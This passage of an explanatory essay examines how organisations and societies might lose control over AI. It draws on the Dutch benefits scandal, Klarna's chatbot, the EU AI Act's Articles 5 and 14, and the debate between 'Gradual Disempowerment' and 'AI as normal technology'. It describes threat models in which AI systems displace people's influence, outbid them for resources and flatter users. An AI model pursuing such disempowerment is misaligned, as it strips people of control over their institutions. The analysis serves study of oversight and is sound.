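A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

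Automation bias could explain only the first of these failures, and even there the officials lacked the information they needed to disagree. Palmen noticed what was wrong but could not change it, and those who could did not act on her memo. A better explanation of each risk score might have helped some parents, but it would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place.

### Klarna's return to hiring

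Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service chatbot built with OpenAI's technology in early 2024. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that Klarna had shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reduce that to 2,000.

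In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, as Fortune (2025) reports. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which staff logged in from home to work when needed, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped that these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents who worked for Klarna through outside firms.

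Klarna changed course less than reports of a reversal suggest. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company would still not replace employees who left and was hiring only freelance agents for customer service. By early 2026, according to Sacra, its chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents.

On the goal-based account of control, Klarna seems to have kept control or regained it quickly. It wanted customer service that was both cheap and good, found that it was only cheap, and changed course within about fifteen months. It probably helped that thousands of human agents were still answering customers, so Klarna did not have to rebuild its human service from nothing. But the evidence that quality fell comes from Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, who had a reason to criticise the old service because he had just announced a better one.

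### Steps by which an organisation could lose control

Together, the two cases and the research on reviewers suggest a possible sequence. An organisation adopts AI to save time or money, then employs fewer people who can do the work themselves. Those who remain get less practice, and they still approve the AI's output but can no longer judge it well. When the organisation discovers a problem, it has to hire and train people before it can go back to its old way of working.

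| Step | Dutch benefits office | Klarna |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption for speed or cost | Partly, since the main aim was to catch fraud | Yes |
| Fewer staff | Not shown | Yes |
| Fading skill | Not shown | Not shown |
| Review as a formality | Largely, since reviewers did not know the reasons for a score | Not shown |
| Costly return | Yes, with years of compensation and a government's resignation | Only in part, since hiring resumed fairly quickly |

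Neither case shows the whole sequence, and neither shows skill fading. The best evidence that skills fade comes from the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have other possible explanations. The Dutch case suggests that the steps need not come in order. Review there became a formality because nobody told officials what they were reviewing, and there is no sign that they had lost a skill.

An organisation can test whether its review has become a formality by planting mistakes and counting how many its staff catch. Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of real luggage. A benefits office could add 100 false fraud warnings a year to its officials' queue. If they approved 90 of them, the office would learn that its officials rarely caught false warnings before any parent lost money.

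### Two articles of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats a tool's influence on people's minds and an organisation's control over a tool as separate problems. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems, while Article 14 requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits.

Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the distortion. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a similar way.

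These conditions leave out most of the influence researchers have measured. The biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions without their noticing, but it would be hard to prove that a shift of half a point on a scale caused significant harm. Ruth's assistant would almost certainly be legal, since it made open suggestions that she could refuse. But a broader ban could also cover advertisers, teachers and apps that remind people to exercise.

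Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, but Green's evidence suggests that awareness will not be enough. In the Dutch case, Article 14 might have helped the officials who could not interpret a risk score, but not Palmen, whose problem was with her superiors. Klarna's chatbot probably falls outside the article if it only answers customers' questions, because ordinary customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

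Articles 5 and 14 also start to apply on different dates. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026 and also added new prohibited practices. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems inside other products, such as medical devices, according to the trade association Leaseurope. A benefits office in the EU can therefore use a high-risk system for another year before Article 14 applies to it, although data protection law already restricts decisions made without human involvement.

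### Whether competition could remove people step by step

The Dutch government and Klarna could both change course because people still ran them and other people could complain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole societies could lose this ability without any AI trying to seize power. In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, partly because people vote, shop and strike, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
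2. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, the systems need people less, and people's other means of influence weaken too.
3. Competition forces the change, since firms and states that keep people in charge lose out to those that do not.
4. Each system affects the others, for example when companies that have grown rich through AI pay to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps for good.

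Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy of 100 pays its workers 60, then grows to 1,000 after AI takes over most jobs and pays them 100. The workers are richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, so firms have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

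The other 90% still belongs to someone. If people own the machines, a fall in wages moves influence from workers to owners, but not yet to AI. The argument therefore also depends on the owners handing their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners to do this, because a firm that waits for people to approve each investment would be slower than its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in culture, as artists and companions. The trial in which X's algorithm changed whom people followed shows that software can already affect which views spread. But people wrote most of the posts on X and chose to follow the accounts, so the trial is evidence that software influences people, not that it replaces them.

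For governments, the argument is that if they depended on taxes from AI profits, they would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer needed. Countries that depend on oil are a rough comparison, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway has stayed democratic, probably because it had democratic institutions before it found oil. That is somewhat reassuring for existing democracies, but Norway, unlike the governments in this argument, still needs its citizens to work.

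The third step is the easiest to check against experience, and so far the evidence is mixed. Competition may have pushed Klarna to replace people, but it also gave the company a reason to bring some back, because customers who dislike a chatbot can shop elsewhere. Dutch parents had no other benefits office to go to, and their complaints had little effect for years. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Klarna's customers mattered only because they had money to spend, and most of them earn that money by working.

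*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption looks safer than it did in early 2025, but better AI does not by itself make an organisation hand over its decisions. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, have since helped Sharma and colleagues look for disempowerment in conversations with Claude. That study measured what happens to individual users, and nobody has yet measured the five steps in a similar way for an economy or a state.

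### The case that institutions keep people in control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They compare it to electricity and argue that its largest effects take decades, because developers must first invent methods, firms must then turn them into products, and organisations must slowly rearrange their work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which gives managers, regulators and users many chances to intervene.

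If they are right, societies will have time to notice the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but this will help only if people act in that time. Dutch officials had more than two years between Palmen's memo and the court's change of mind, and thousands of parents stayed in debt throughout. Slow adoption also does not answer the argument about competition, since a slow process can still have the same result.

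Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI. Research on automation bias suggests that people will often do this badly if it means approving AI output one case at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they mean something broader, because they want most limits on AI to be set outside the system. For example, a bank that caps an AI agent's spending at £500 a day does not need anyone to notice each bad purchase.

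Since then they have kept the main argument but emphasised its conditions more. In the 2025 guide they accepted that AI companions and the harms of sycophancy had surprised most observers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that the framework holds unless there is some future break with the past, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts their view of the labour market. Thompson cites US unemployment below 5% and gains in employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan also write that the American government is poor at the ordinary policymaking their approach depends on. In November 2026,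 *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan) described institutions as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform.

This is a substantial concession, because institutions are supposed to keep people in control while adoption proceeds. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue more confidently that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, does not promise a bureaucracy without people. But the Dutch benefits office was staffed by people, so keeping people in a bureaucracy is not enough to give the public control.

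The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what follows the world they describe, while Kulveit and colleagues focus mostly on where the process ends. They disagree, however, about what happens to an organisation that chooses to rely less on AI. Kulveit and colleagues' third step is right if such organisations usually lose to rivals that automate further. If they usually do well, competition need not remove people. Klarna's case does not settle the question, because it is only one company and its chatbot now does more of the work than it did before the company started hiring again.
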